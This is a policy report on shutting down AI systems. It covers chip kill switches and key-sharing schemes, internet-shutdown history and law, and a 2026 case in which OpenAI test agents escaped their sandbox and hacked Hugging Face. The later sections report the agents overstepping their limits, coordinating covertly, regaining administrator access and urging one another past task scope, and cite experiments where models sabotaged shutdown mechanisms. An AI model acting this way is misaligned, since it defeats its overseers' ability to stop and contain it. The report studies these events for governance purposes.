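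Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could produce a first firmware version in about three months and a more robust one in six. The estimate was rough because the relevant details of the chips are not public. A firmware lock would be vulnerable to physical attack. The H100's existing protections are meant to keep cloud customers from interfering with one another, not to stop an owner with physical access to the chip.

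*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, and classes hardware off switches as plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's security blocks can stay so small once engineers add defenses against attacks such as brief voltage changes that make a circuit skip a check. Barnett and colleagues, too, give controls inside chips their lowest grade for readiness, and they give their highest to controls at the data center, where inspectors can count the machines or have them disconnected.

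The 2024 think tank report estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If a chipmaker started at the end of 2026, licensed chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would keep working without a license unless their owners installed a firmware lock.

Ansari argues that the lock is strong enough to deter companies and criminals if breaking it costs more than obeying the rules. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably open individual chips, but it could hardly alter thousands of them one at a time, and inspectors might find traces of the tampering. The greater danger is that a government secretly changes the design at the factory, which would affect every chip made there.

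### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of "backdoors" in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration had stopped sales of the chip in April and said in July that it would let them resume. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and to claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

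Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s device for encrypting phone calls that gave the US government a way to listen in and that researchers found to be flawed. He rejected the comparison with phones that can be erased remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

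Reber's statement was about the chips Nvidia had sold, and didn't rule out the company adding a switch later. Petrie had argued a year earlier that a firmware update might be enough to add one to the H100. A buyer therefore has to trust both the chip and every update it installs later. Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so security may have been only part of the reason.

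### The Chip Security Act

The proposal that worried the Chinese regulator was the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

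The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the committee's version of the bill, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it wouldn't have to disable the chip or be inside it. The mechanisms listed in the draft include on-site audits, certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips, and location checks over a network.

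A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds to come back, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, because light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

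The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this. Foster's account is secondhand, but it fits the demonstrations on H100s.

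Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would let a smuggler prepare for an inspection. If the Commerce Department chose audits alone, exported chips would need no new technology.

The White House opposed the bill and two related ones on chip exports, according to Semafor, and Beijing denounced all three in July as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Congressional leaders nevertheless agreed to add all three to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to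 China* (2026). The negotiated text, released on December 8, included the three bills, but both chambers still had to vote on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

The Chip Security Act could make an off switch easier to add, though it would not create one. Researchers have proposed "region locking", in which a chip stops working unless its location is verified.

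### The case for a lock and the case against

All the shutdown powers in the earlier cases depend on someone obeying an order or on officials reaching the machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that disable themselves if someone moves them without permission, tampers with them or lets their license expire. These chips would stop, along with any open-weight model running on them, even if their operator refused to cooperate and the host state protected the operator. The paper presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security or a replacement for export controls.

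Security experts object that an attacker could use the same switch. Smuggled chips could run indefinitely if someone stole the signing key, and all the chips that depended on the key would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which supports building an off switch, asks how to prevent a misaligned AI system from using it to shut down other AI systems. In a country with thousands of separately run data centers, the switch would give them all the same weakness.

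Governments that import chips also have to consider the risk of coercion. The United States could threaten to disable the chips that an ally's hospitals and banks rely on during a trade dispute, and the June order to Anthropic showed that it was willing to cut off allies without warning. Ansari contrasts this power with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the countries concerned and cannot turn off a reactor remotely.

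Buyers may respond by choosing other suppliers. According to Techkoll, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China should have access to earlier generations of chips so that it keeps depending on American technology. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by pushing the rival country to develop its own chips faster.

Supporters reply that better checks would allow more exports. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that without such checks officials have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a similar argument for countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries of the United States. The argument is persuasive for a buyer who couldn't otherwise get the chips, but a French company that can already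 buy them would accept a new risk and get nothing in return.

The case for location checks is currently much stronger than for off switches. Location checks address smuggling, which is already happening, and engineers have shown that they can work. A mistaken result leads to an inquiry rather than a data center shutdown.

### Who could hold the signing key

Petrie (2024) leaves open who should approve licenses, but argues that it probably shouldn't be the chipmaker, which might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. A chipmaker also has to obey its own government, so letting it approve licenses would not reassure a foreign buyer.

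*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with three colleagues, proposes that all or most of a group of governments would have to approve a license. If only the seller's government could approve licenses, it could use that power to coerce the buyer. Giving sole control to the buyer's government would remove the seller's protection against smuggling, because the buyer could license diverted chips.

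If a license needs signatures from *k* of the *n* key holders, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

| Key holders | Signatures needed for a license | Who can stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 1 | The seller alone |
| Seller and buyer | 2 | Either one alone |
| Seller, buyer and a third party | 2 | Any two together |
| Six governments | 4 | Any three together |

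If the seller and buyer share the key equally, so that both must approve each license, the seller can still stop the chips alone. This doesn't protect a buyer who fears being cut off. The buyer gains only the ability to stop the chips too, which a host state already has. The smallest arrangement that protects both sides has three key holders, any two of whom can approve a license. Without the third holder's cooperation, the United States, as the seller, could not stop the chips, and the buyer could not license smuggled ones.

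This arrangement depends heavily on the third party. For the United States and France, it might be another ally or an international body. It is hard to think of one that the United States and China would both trust with China's data centers. Requiring fewer signatures makes it harder for a few governments to cut off the chips, but easier for a thief to collect enough keys to forge a license. Ansari rates a related proposal, in which several parties would have to approve a large training run, as speculative. The proposal has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if one of the parties doesn't answer.

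The holders would also need rules on when to refuse a license, how an owner could appeal and what would justify a restart. Restarting the chips would take only a new set of signatures, so the hard part would be getting the governments to agree.

Even a well-designed agreement would depend on the buyer believing the chip contained no other switch. Petrie proposes that auditors check the design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits to look for changes. The seller would have to reveal some of its most valuable trade secrets to inspectors the buyer trusts.

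## What governments have done with the power to shut down the internet

No government has yet used an off switch in a chip, and laws on shutting down AI systems are too new to show how officials will use them. Internet shutdowns are the longest record of how governments use emergency powers to disconnect people. A shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet or phone service, either for everyone in an area or for the users of a particular platform, and hundreds now happen every year.

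### Egypt in 2011

On January 25, 2011, Egyptians began mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Just after midnight on January 28, the country's main internet providers stopped routing traffic, according to the trade publication CIO. The government apparently wanted to keep activists from coordinating a large demonstration in Cairo. Silicon UK's *Internet Blackout Costs Egypt £56m* reports that 91 percent of Egypt's networks were down for five days, until February 2.

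Egypt was easy to disconnect because it had only a handful of providers and the government owned the lines through which traffic entered the country. Vodafone and France Télécom, a major shareholder in the Egyptian operator Mobinil, said officials had also told them to shut off mobile service, according to Radsch (2011). Both spoke out against the orders but obeyed them, which brought them a great deal of bad press abroad. One internet provider, Noor, stayed online longer than the rest. Radsch finds it credible that this was because its clients included Coca-Cola and ExxonMobil.

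The OECD estimated that Egypt's internet shutdown cost about $18 million a day, or $90 million in all. It based this on the share of Egypt's economy that came from telecommunications and internet services, which was 3 to 4 percent. The estimate is a minimum, according to CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services*, because it leaves out losses in tourism, online shops and call centers. The OECD also warned that Egypt would find it much harder to persuade foreign companies that its networks were reliable, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011).

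Mubarak resigned two weeks after the shutdown began. Jan Rydzak, then a researcher at Stanford, argues in ThePrint's *From Sri Lanka to Kashmir, shutting down social media actually fuels more violence* that the shutdown backfired. Without Facebook event pages, people organized in their own neighborhoods, and the protests spread from Tahrir Square to more places than the security forces could control at once. The protests were already growing, though, so Mubarak might have fallen anyway. In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined him and other former officials more than $90 million for the cutoff, according to an Al Jazeera report that Eubanks (2011) forwarded to a mailing list for network engineers.

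### The count for 2025

Access Now, a digital rights organization, has tracked internet shutdowns since 2016. It found at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). Myanmar had 95, India 65 and Pakistan 20. Of these 313 shutdowns, 125 happened during armed conflict, 64 during protests and political instability, 12 during elections and 11 during school or university exams. Some shutdowns fall into two of these groups.

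The total mixes very different events. Both a block on one messaging app and a national blackout count as shutdowns. Six of the exam shutdowns were in Iraq. Each covers a whole exam period, and together they involved 36 nationwide interruptions and 16 more in the Kurdish region. The total also includes Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid and attacks by hackers, neither of which is an order to a provider. Access Now campaigns against all shutdowns, but it publishes its data and methods and warns that it probably misses some cases.

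Officials often give no reason at all. Leaving aside India, where the law requires them to publish shutdown orders, authorities acknowledged only about a third of the shutdowns during protests. When they did explain themselves, they usually cited national security or public safety. Other explanations were more specific:

| Place, 2025 | Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 26 social media platforms had not registered with the government | The ban set off protests in which more than 75 people died, and the prime minister resigned |
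| Thai border with Myanmar | Thailand wanted to stop online scam centers on the other side | The centers switched to satellite internet and generators, while local people lost service |
| Cameroon | Operators blamed a fault where an undersea cable comes ashore | Service failed during a disputed vote count, and the Central African Republic lost its connection too |

Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering in Cameroon because internet service returned within a day. That is weak evidence by itself, since engineers can also repair a real fault in a day, but the timing of the outage is more suspicious.

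Iran's blackout of January 2026 was among the most complete the country has imposed. The authorities cut off the internet during mass protests and jammed satellite connections, which some Iranians were using illegally to stay online. By February 12, a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings and was still investigating more than 11,730 other cases. Rosson and Anthonio conclude that the government was trying to hide these abuses. The blackout made the deaths harder to document as they happened and kept families from finding out who was alive.

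*India's internet shutdowns are like 'invisibility cloaks'*, by the German broadcaster DW, reviewed news reports on shutdowns in India and found state violence in almost half of the cases. Its broad definition of state violence included gunfights with militants, so this doesn't mean that officials ordered half of the shutdowns to conceal a crime.

### Whether shutdowns calm unrest

Governments commonly say that a shutdown will stop rumors and prevent violence. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Rydzak tested this claim in India. He matched daily records of thousands of protests in all 36 Indian states and territories in 2016 with the place, date and length of each shutdown. He then compared how protests developed from day to day with and without internet access.

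Rydzak found that during a shutdown, each further day of protest brought more violence than he would have expected if people had stayed online. The effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. His explanation is that a peaceful march takes much more planning than a riot, so people who can't communicate turn from marching to rioting. However, peaceful protest became more common when the state used violence during a shutdown, which counts against this explanation.

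The study cannot prove that shutdowns cause violence, because officials tend to cut off the internet when they expect a protest to turn violent, and some of the extra violence might have happened anyway. The data also cover only one year in one country, and Indian authorities often disconnect a few districts rather than a whole state.

Ruohonen (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests*, found in a comparison of countries that shutdowns tend to coincide with fewer protests. Both results could be true, because a shutdown might keep many peaceful people at home and make those who still go out more violent. A government that only wants smaller crowds might consider that a success. But Rydzak wrote in 2019 that no government had ever presented evidence that a shutdown had protected the public, and the burden of proof should be on the officials who disconnect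 everyone.

### The tests that courts apply

In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned measures that intentionally disrupt access to information online in violation of international human rights law (Internet Society, 2026). The resolution is not binding, and national courts have had to decide when a shutdown is lawful. India's Supreme Court did so in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* in January 2020.

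The case began in August 2019, when the Indian government ended Kashmir's special constitutional status and cut off its mobile, internet and landline connections. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of a Kashmiri newspaper, told the court that she could not get her paper out. The judges held that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet, and that a shutdown has to pass several tests:

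- **A basis in law.** Officials must act under a statute or rules that allow the shutdown, and give their reasons in the order.
- **Necessity.** They need material showing that there is an emergency or a threat to public safety that calls for this measure.
- **Proportionality.** They must consider milder measures and limit the shutdown in area and time. An indefinite suspension is unlawful.
- **Publication.** They must publish the order, so that the people it affects can challenge it in court.

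The court also required a committee to review each continuing suspension every seven working days. The court told the government to review its orders in Kashmir against these tests, but did not restore internet access there itself.

Indian officials have not always followed the judgment. In September 2021 the state of Rajasthan cut off mobile internet to prevent cheating in an exam for teachers. According to *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023), an economics paper that uses this shutdown as its test case, this caused a near-total blackout because so many people go online only by phone. Disconnecting millions of people seems a disproportionate way to supervise an exam. In Delhi, people protesting the government's mismanagement of exams have faced routine suspensions of mobile internet and jammers around protest sites, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns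 and Pervasive Surveillance*.

In 2025 a West African regional court declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful, and campaigners in Kenya have challenged four shutdowns in the High Court. Court rulings usually come long after service has returned, so they do little for someone who needed an ambulance during the shutdown, though they can deter future ones.

### The American power under section 706

The United States has a law that would fail most of the Indian tests. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) lets the president close communications facilities. It goes back to a 1912 radio law, which President Wilson used in the First World War to put all radio stations under the Navy. Congress added wire communications in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and last made a substantive change to the section in 1951.

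| | Radio, which includes mobile networks | Wire, which includes telephone and cable lines |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency | A state or threat of war |
| When the power ends | No fixed date | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress chooses |

The president can use Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 without a judge's approval or advance notice to Congress. The owner of a facility can claim compensation if the government uses it, but the section provides none if the government only closes it. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the act also doesn't define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would constrain a president. Courts are unlikely to supply a definition. In 1919 the Supreme Court refused to examine whether Wilson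 had abused a similar wartime power over telephone companies, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*.

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a new presidential power to respond to cyberattacks, which critics called an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that the president already had one in section 706, and Lieberman said their bill would offer a more precise alternative. The bill, S. 3480, covered only the most critical systems. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), it limited emergency measures to 30 days at a time, required Congress's approval after 120 days, and obliged the president to use the "least disruptive means feasible".

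The committee approved the bill unanimously, but the "kill switch" nickname stuck, and on February 1, 2011, with Egypt still offline, the sponsors were again denying that they wanted one. The advocacy group Free Press (2011) objected that the bill's definition of an emergency was vague and its checks ineffective. The bill never became law, and the senators' 2012 version had no emergency power, according to law professor David Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* The critics had defeated a power with time limits, but the older power in section 706, which has very few such limits, remained in place. Representative Anna Eshoo proposed limits on section 706 in 2020, but they didn't pass either. Matthew Conaty, a former Federal Communications Commission (FCC) official who studies the section, said in GBH's *How a century-old law could be used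 to assert presidential control* (2025) that he knew of nobody then working to reform it.

Nobody has tested whether section 706 applies to an AI service. The best argument that it does is the act's definition of wire communication, which includes the "facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to sending writing, pictures and sounds by cable. A chatbot's answers travel by cable, and in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, reads the section as covering internet networks. But a model produces an answer before anyone transmits it, so the processors that run the model are not obviously part of the communication. The Senate committee doubted that the president could use the section to direct a company outside the communications sector, or to order anything milder than closing a network.

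The section is therefore better suited to cutting a data center's network connections than to disabling one model. Cutting those connections would disconnect every other customer in the building, as would the British proposal to shut down whole data centers. It would be easier to carry out than a national blackout, however. The United States is hard to disconnect because it has more than 40 internet providers, according to the Belfer Center's *The Saga of the 'Internet Kill Switch'*, whereas a single AI company may depend on a few large sites. A president who wanted to stop a particular model would probably still choose export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June without an emergency proclamation.

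### What carries over to AI

Egypt could count on Vodafone to obey because the company had equipment, staff and a license in the country. An AI company is in the same position in its home state, and Anthropic complied with the June order within hours. Corporate resistance is therefore a poor safeguard against a bad order, so the law has to limit what governments can order.

Indian officials used a power meant for emergencies and public safety to supervise an exam, which shows the risk of loosely worded grounds. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of "loss of control" is loose enough to allow similar uses. The bill's lack of an end date for shutdowns is also a concern, since 75 of the internet shutdowns that Access Now recorded in 2025 continued into 2026. The scam centers on the Thai border show that the intended target may be the best prepared to get around a cutoff, as a criminal group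 with its own copy of an open-weight model would be.

Rydzak's findings on violence apply less well to AI shutdowns. Protesters respond to a blackout by changing their tactics, but a model stops when its servers stop, however its users react. An AI shutdown could therefore achieve its aim where an internet shutdown fails, provided that nobody else is running a copy of the model.

An AI order can also be much narrower than an internet shutdown. A government can direct it at one company or one model and leave phones, news sites and emergency calls working, so it should do far less harm. But that also makes it easier to use, since a government that would hesitate to disconnect a whole country may be readier to disconnect one service. The number of blocks on individual communications platforms rose from 58 in 2023 to 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025, much faster than the number of shutdowns overall.

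People use chatbots to look things up, translate foreign news and find out what their rights are. During a crackdown like Iran's, a chatbot that answered questions about the killings would be an obvious target, and officials could describe its removal as a safety measure. An AI shutdown order can therefore restrict access to information even when its stated purpose is security, and the tests from the Bhasin case are a sensible minimum for such an order. Officials might have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, such as the details of a jailbreak that others could copy, but they could still publish the order, its legal basis and its expiry date. In June the public learned the wording of the Commerce Department's letter from the press.

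## Stopping an AI agent that runs across several companies

An AI agent can pass through several companies' systems before anyone knows who runs it, whereas Egyptian officials knew which companies to call when they cut off the internet. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In the policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish.

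### Nine days to find the source

OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would show everything the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without free access to the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and 700 joined the attack. Perez takes these figures from a review of the agents' behavior by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations.

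Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags the agents' activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes offline an internal server that the agents have taken over |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and the agents reach the internet again the next day |
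| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose staff detect them and shut them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing its source |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own network, and it starts stopping the test |
| July 20 | The two companies realize that they are investigating the same agents |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
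| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version from the same model family and shuts it down |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. Its staff closed the flaws that the agents had exploited, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen login credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but couldn't tell which model powered the agents. The commercial AI models they first tried refused to analyze the log, because safeguards against hacking could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company thus used a Chinese model to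 defend itself against an American one.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. But Hugging Face didn't know which laboratory. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

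The companies connected the two incidents almost by accident. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found while investigating its own agents, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then realized the two incidents were the same, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This was nine days after the intrusion began and seven days after it ended.

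The agents kept running during those seven days. Hugging Face had shut them out of its systems, but they went on attacking OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to part of it on July 19. Chris Krebs, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that every organization should know whether it can spot an AI inside its network and shut it down fast, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face met that standard within days, but OpenAI, which ran the agents, took much longer.

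OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached anyone else. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know how significant this was. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

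People often fail to use their power to stop something. Perez gives the example of pilots, who are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable but do so only about 3 percent of the time.

### What the authorities did and what an order would have added

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. The FBI knew about it before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that the company "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". Two House members had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and the European Commission later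 sent OpenAI questions. No published account credits a public body with finding the source or stopping the agents.

Until July 20, an official with the power to shut down any AI system would not have known whom to order to do it. The agents had worked through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and through a user's account at another company that OpenAI does not name. Quickly demanding those companies' records might have been more useful than a shutdown power, because investigators might have traced the activity to OpenAI sooner. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal are all American, so a US court could have ordered them to hand over records. If one of them had been in Singapore, investigators would have needed help from Singapore's government.

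Once OpenAI knew, it shut the models down without an order, but it set its own timetable and decided when the shutdown was complete. An order could have set a deadline, required the company to preserve evidence, and let inspectors check the result.

An order could also have required a full account of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that a Modal executive confirmed the attack on the company's customer on July 28. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also targeted a German wiki in a separate incident, but only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

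A duty to report early signs would help only if the deadline were short. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law's definition, which Perez quotes, includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' activity in June may not have met that definition. Even if it had, a 15-day period starting on June 27 would have ended on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The law also doesn't specify what the state should do with such a report.

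### How volunteers contained the Conficker worm

The Conficker worm, a program that copied itself from one Windows computer to another, began spreading in November 2008. Each day, it calculated a new list of internet addresses where infected computers would look for instructions. Researchers who had analyzed its code could calculate the same addresses, so defenders could register or block them before the worm's makers put instructions there.

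This required cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and domain name registries. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, brought them together, according to Perez. In 2009 the worm's makers raised the number of addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, spread over the domains of more than 100 countries. The volunteers still kept them from using most of these addresses, but had no way to clean the infected computers, so the worm remained on millions of them.

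Nobody could compel a member to help. One participant said in a 2011 review, quoted by Perez, that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do" because members would quit. A government could have ordered an unwilling registry to help, or required internet providers to warn customers with infected computers, but only in its own territory. A single uncooperative registry could have left the makers a usable address.

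American courts did intervene against two other networks of infected computers, Waledac in 2010 and Coreflood in 2011. Perez notes that even when a judge acts fast, it still takes time to detect a threat and find a way to interrupt it.

The defenders against Conficker knew each morning which addresses to block. A volunteer group would have had no such list for OpenAI's agents, which chose their routes as they went. When the company closed one route in early July, the agents found another within days. But they needed OpenAI's models and processors, so OpenAI alone could end the whole attack once it knew it was responsible. Agents that ran an open-weight model on hijacked computers would be harder to stop than either Conficker or OpenAI's agents, because they could change routes and would not depend on any one company.

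### Checking who is giving the order

A cloud company that receives a demand to disconnect a customer has to check that it comes from an official with the authority to make it. Otherwise, someone could shut down a competitor by sending a forged demand. In the Coreflood case, a court let the US government replace the criminals' servers and tell infected computers in the United States to stop running the malware. This worked because the malware accepted commands from whoever controlled the servers.

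AI agents can be just as trusting. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. But agents may also ignore a genuine command. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow a shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions rather than the user's message.

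Agents also take instructions from one another. During the July attack, one agent paused because Hugging Face's systems seemed outside its task. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI.

Perez concludes that an agent should neither judge whether a stop command is valid nor be able to disable the mechanism that carries it out. In practice, an official would send the order to a company, whose staff would verify it and cancel the agent's passwords or cut its connections. These steps take time, so governments and companies would need to agree on contacts and how to verify orders before an emergency.

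### Confirming that everything has stopped

OpenAI had trouble finding every copy of its own model on its machines. By July 23 its staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was off, but six days later they found another version still running. They also had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

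Stopping one model would not have been enough either. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An inspector who checked only that the first model was off would have missed the regained access.

Perez treats the channel the agents used to communicate as a seventh place to halt them. OpenAI closed that channel on July 5 without understanding its importance, and the agents built a new one three days later.

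He proposes that before an agent goes into use, every company that would have to help stop it should be bound by a plan. The plan could specify who stops what, in which order, and how each company confirms that it has finished. This would work well for a travel-booking agent that runs on the servers of two companies known in advance. It would not have covered Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test and became involved only when the agents broke in.

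### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

People at two companies stopped the July attack after the built-in barriers had failed. Perez's study of the AI Incident Database suggests that this is the usual pattern when anything stops a harmful AI system at all. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents for the study, and Perez later excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

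| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical control | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Institutions made 209 of the 241 stops. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began producing racist messages, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The share that nobody stopped, 80 percent, probably overstates how often stopping fails, because people seldom report a harm that someone quietly prevented. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete.

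In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified 506 as lacking the necessary legal authority and 126 as lacking the necessary technology.

Legal authority is most often the missing element because most recorded incidents involve information or decisions about people. Courts need no new technology to stop using a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using one such program, COMPAS, despite evidence of racial bias, because no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. By contrast, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white truck in 2016 after its cameras failed to distinguish the truck from a bright sky, and a regulator's order could not have stopped the car in time. In 30 of the 35 cases involving agents, the missing element was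 technical.

The overall finding depends heavily on one of Perez's rules. He told the models to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that what is mainly missing is a duty to remove them. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases classed as legal gaps. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, because no filter can reliably catch such content in advance, the legal share would fall from 80 percent to 28 percent. If they were left out, it would be 58 percent.

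The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Both scores are modest, although kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez gives no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

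He settled some of the models' disagreements himself and the rest by rules. He registered the rules before applying them, but after seeing how the models disagreed on 200 incidents. In most close cases, the rules favored the answer that hurt his argument. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, which suggests that two models can make the same mistake.

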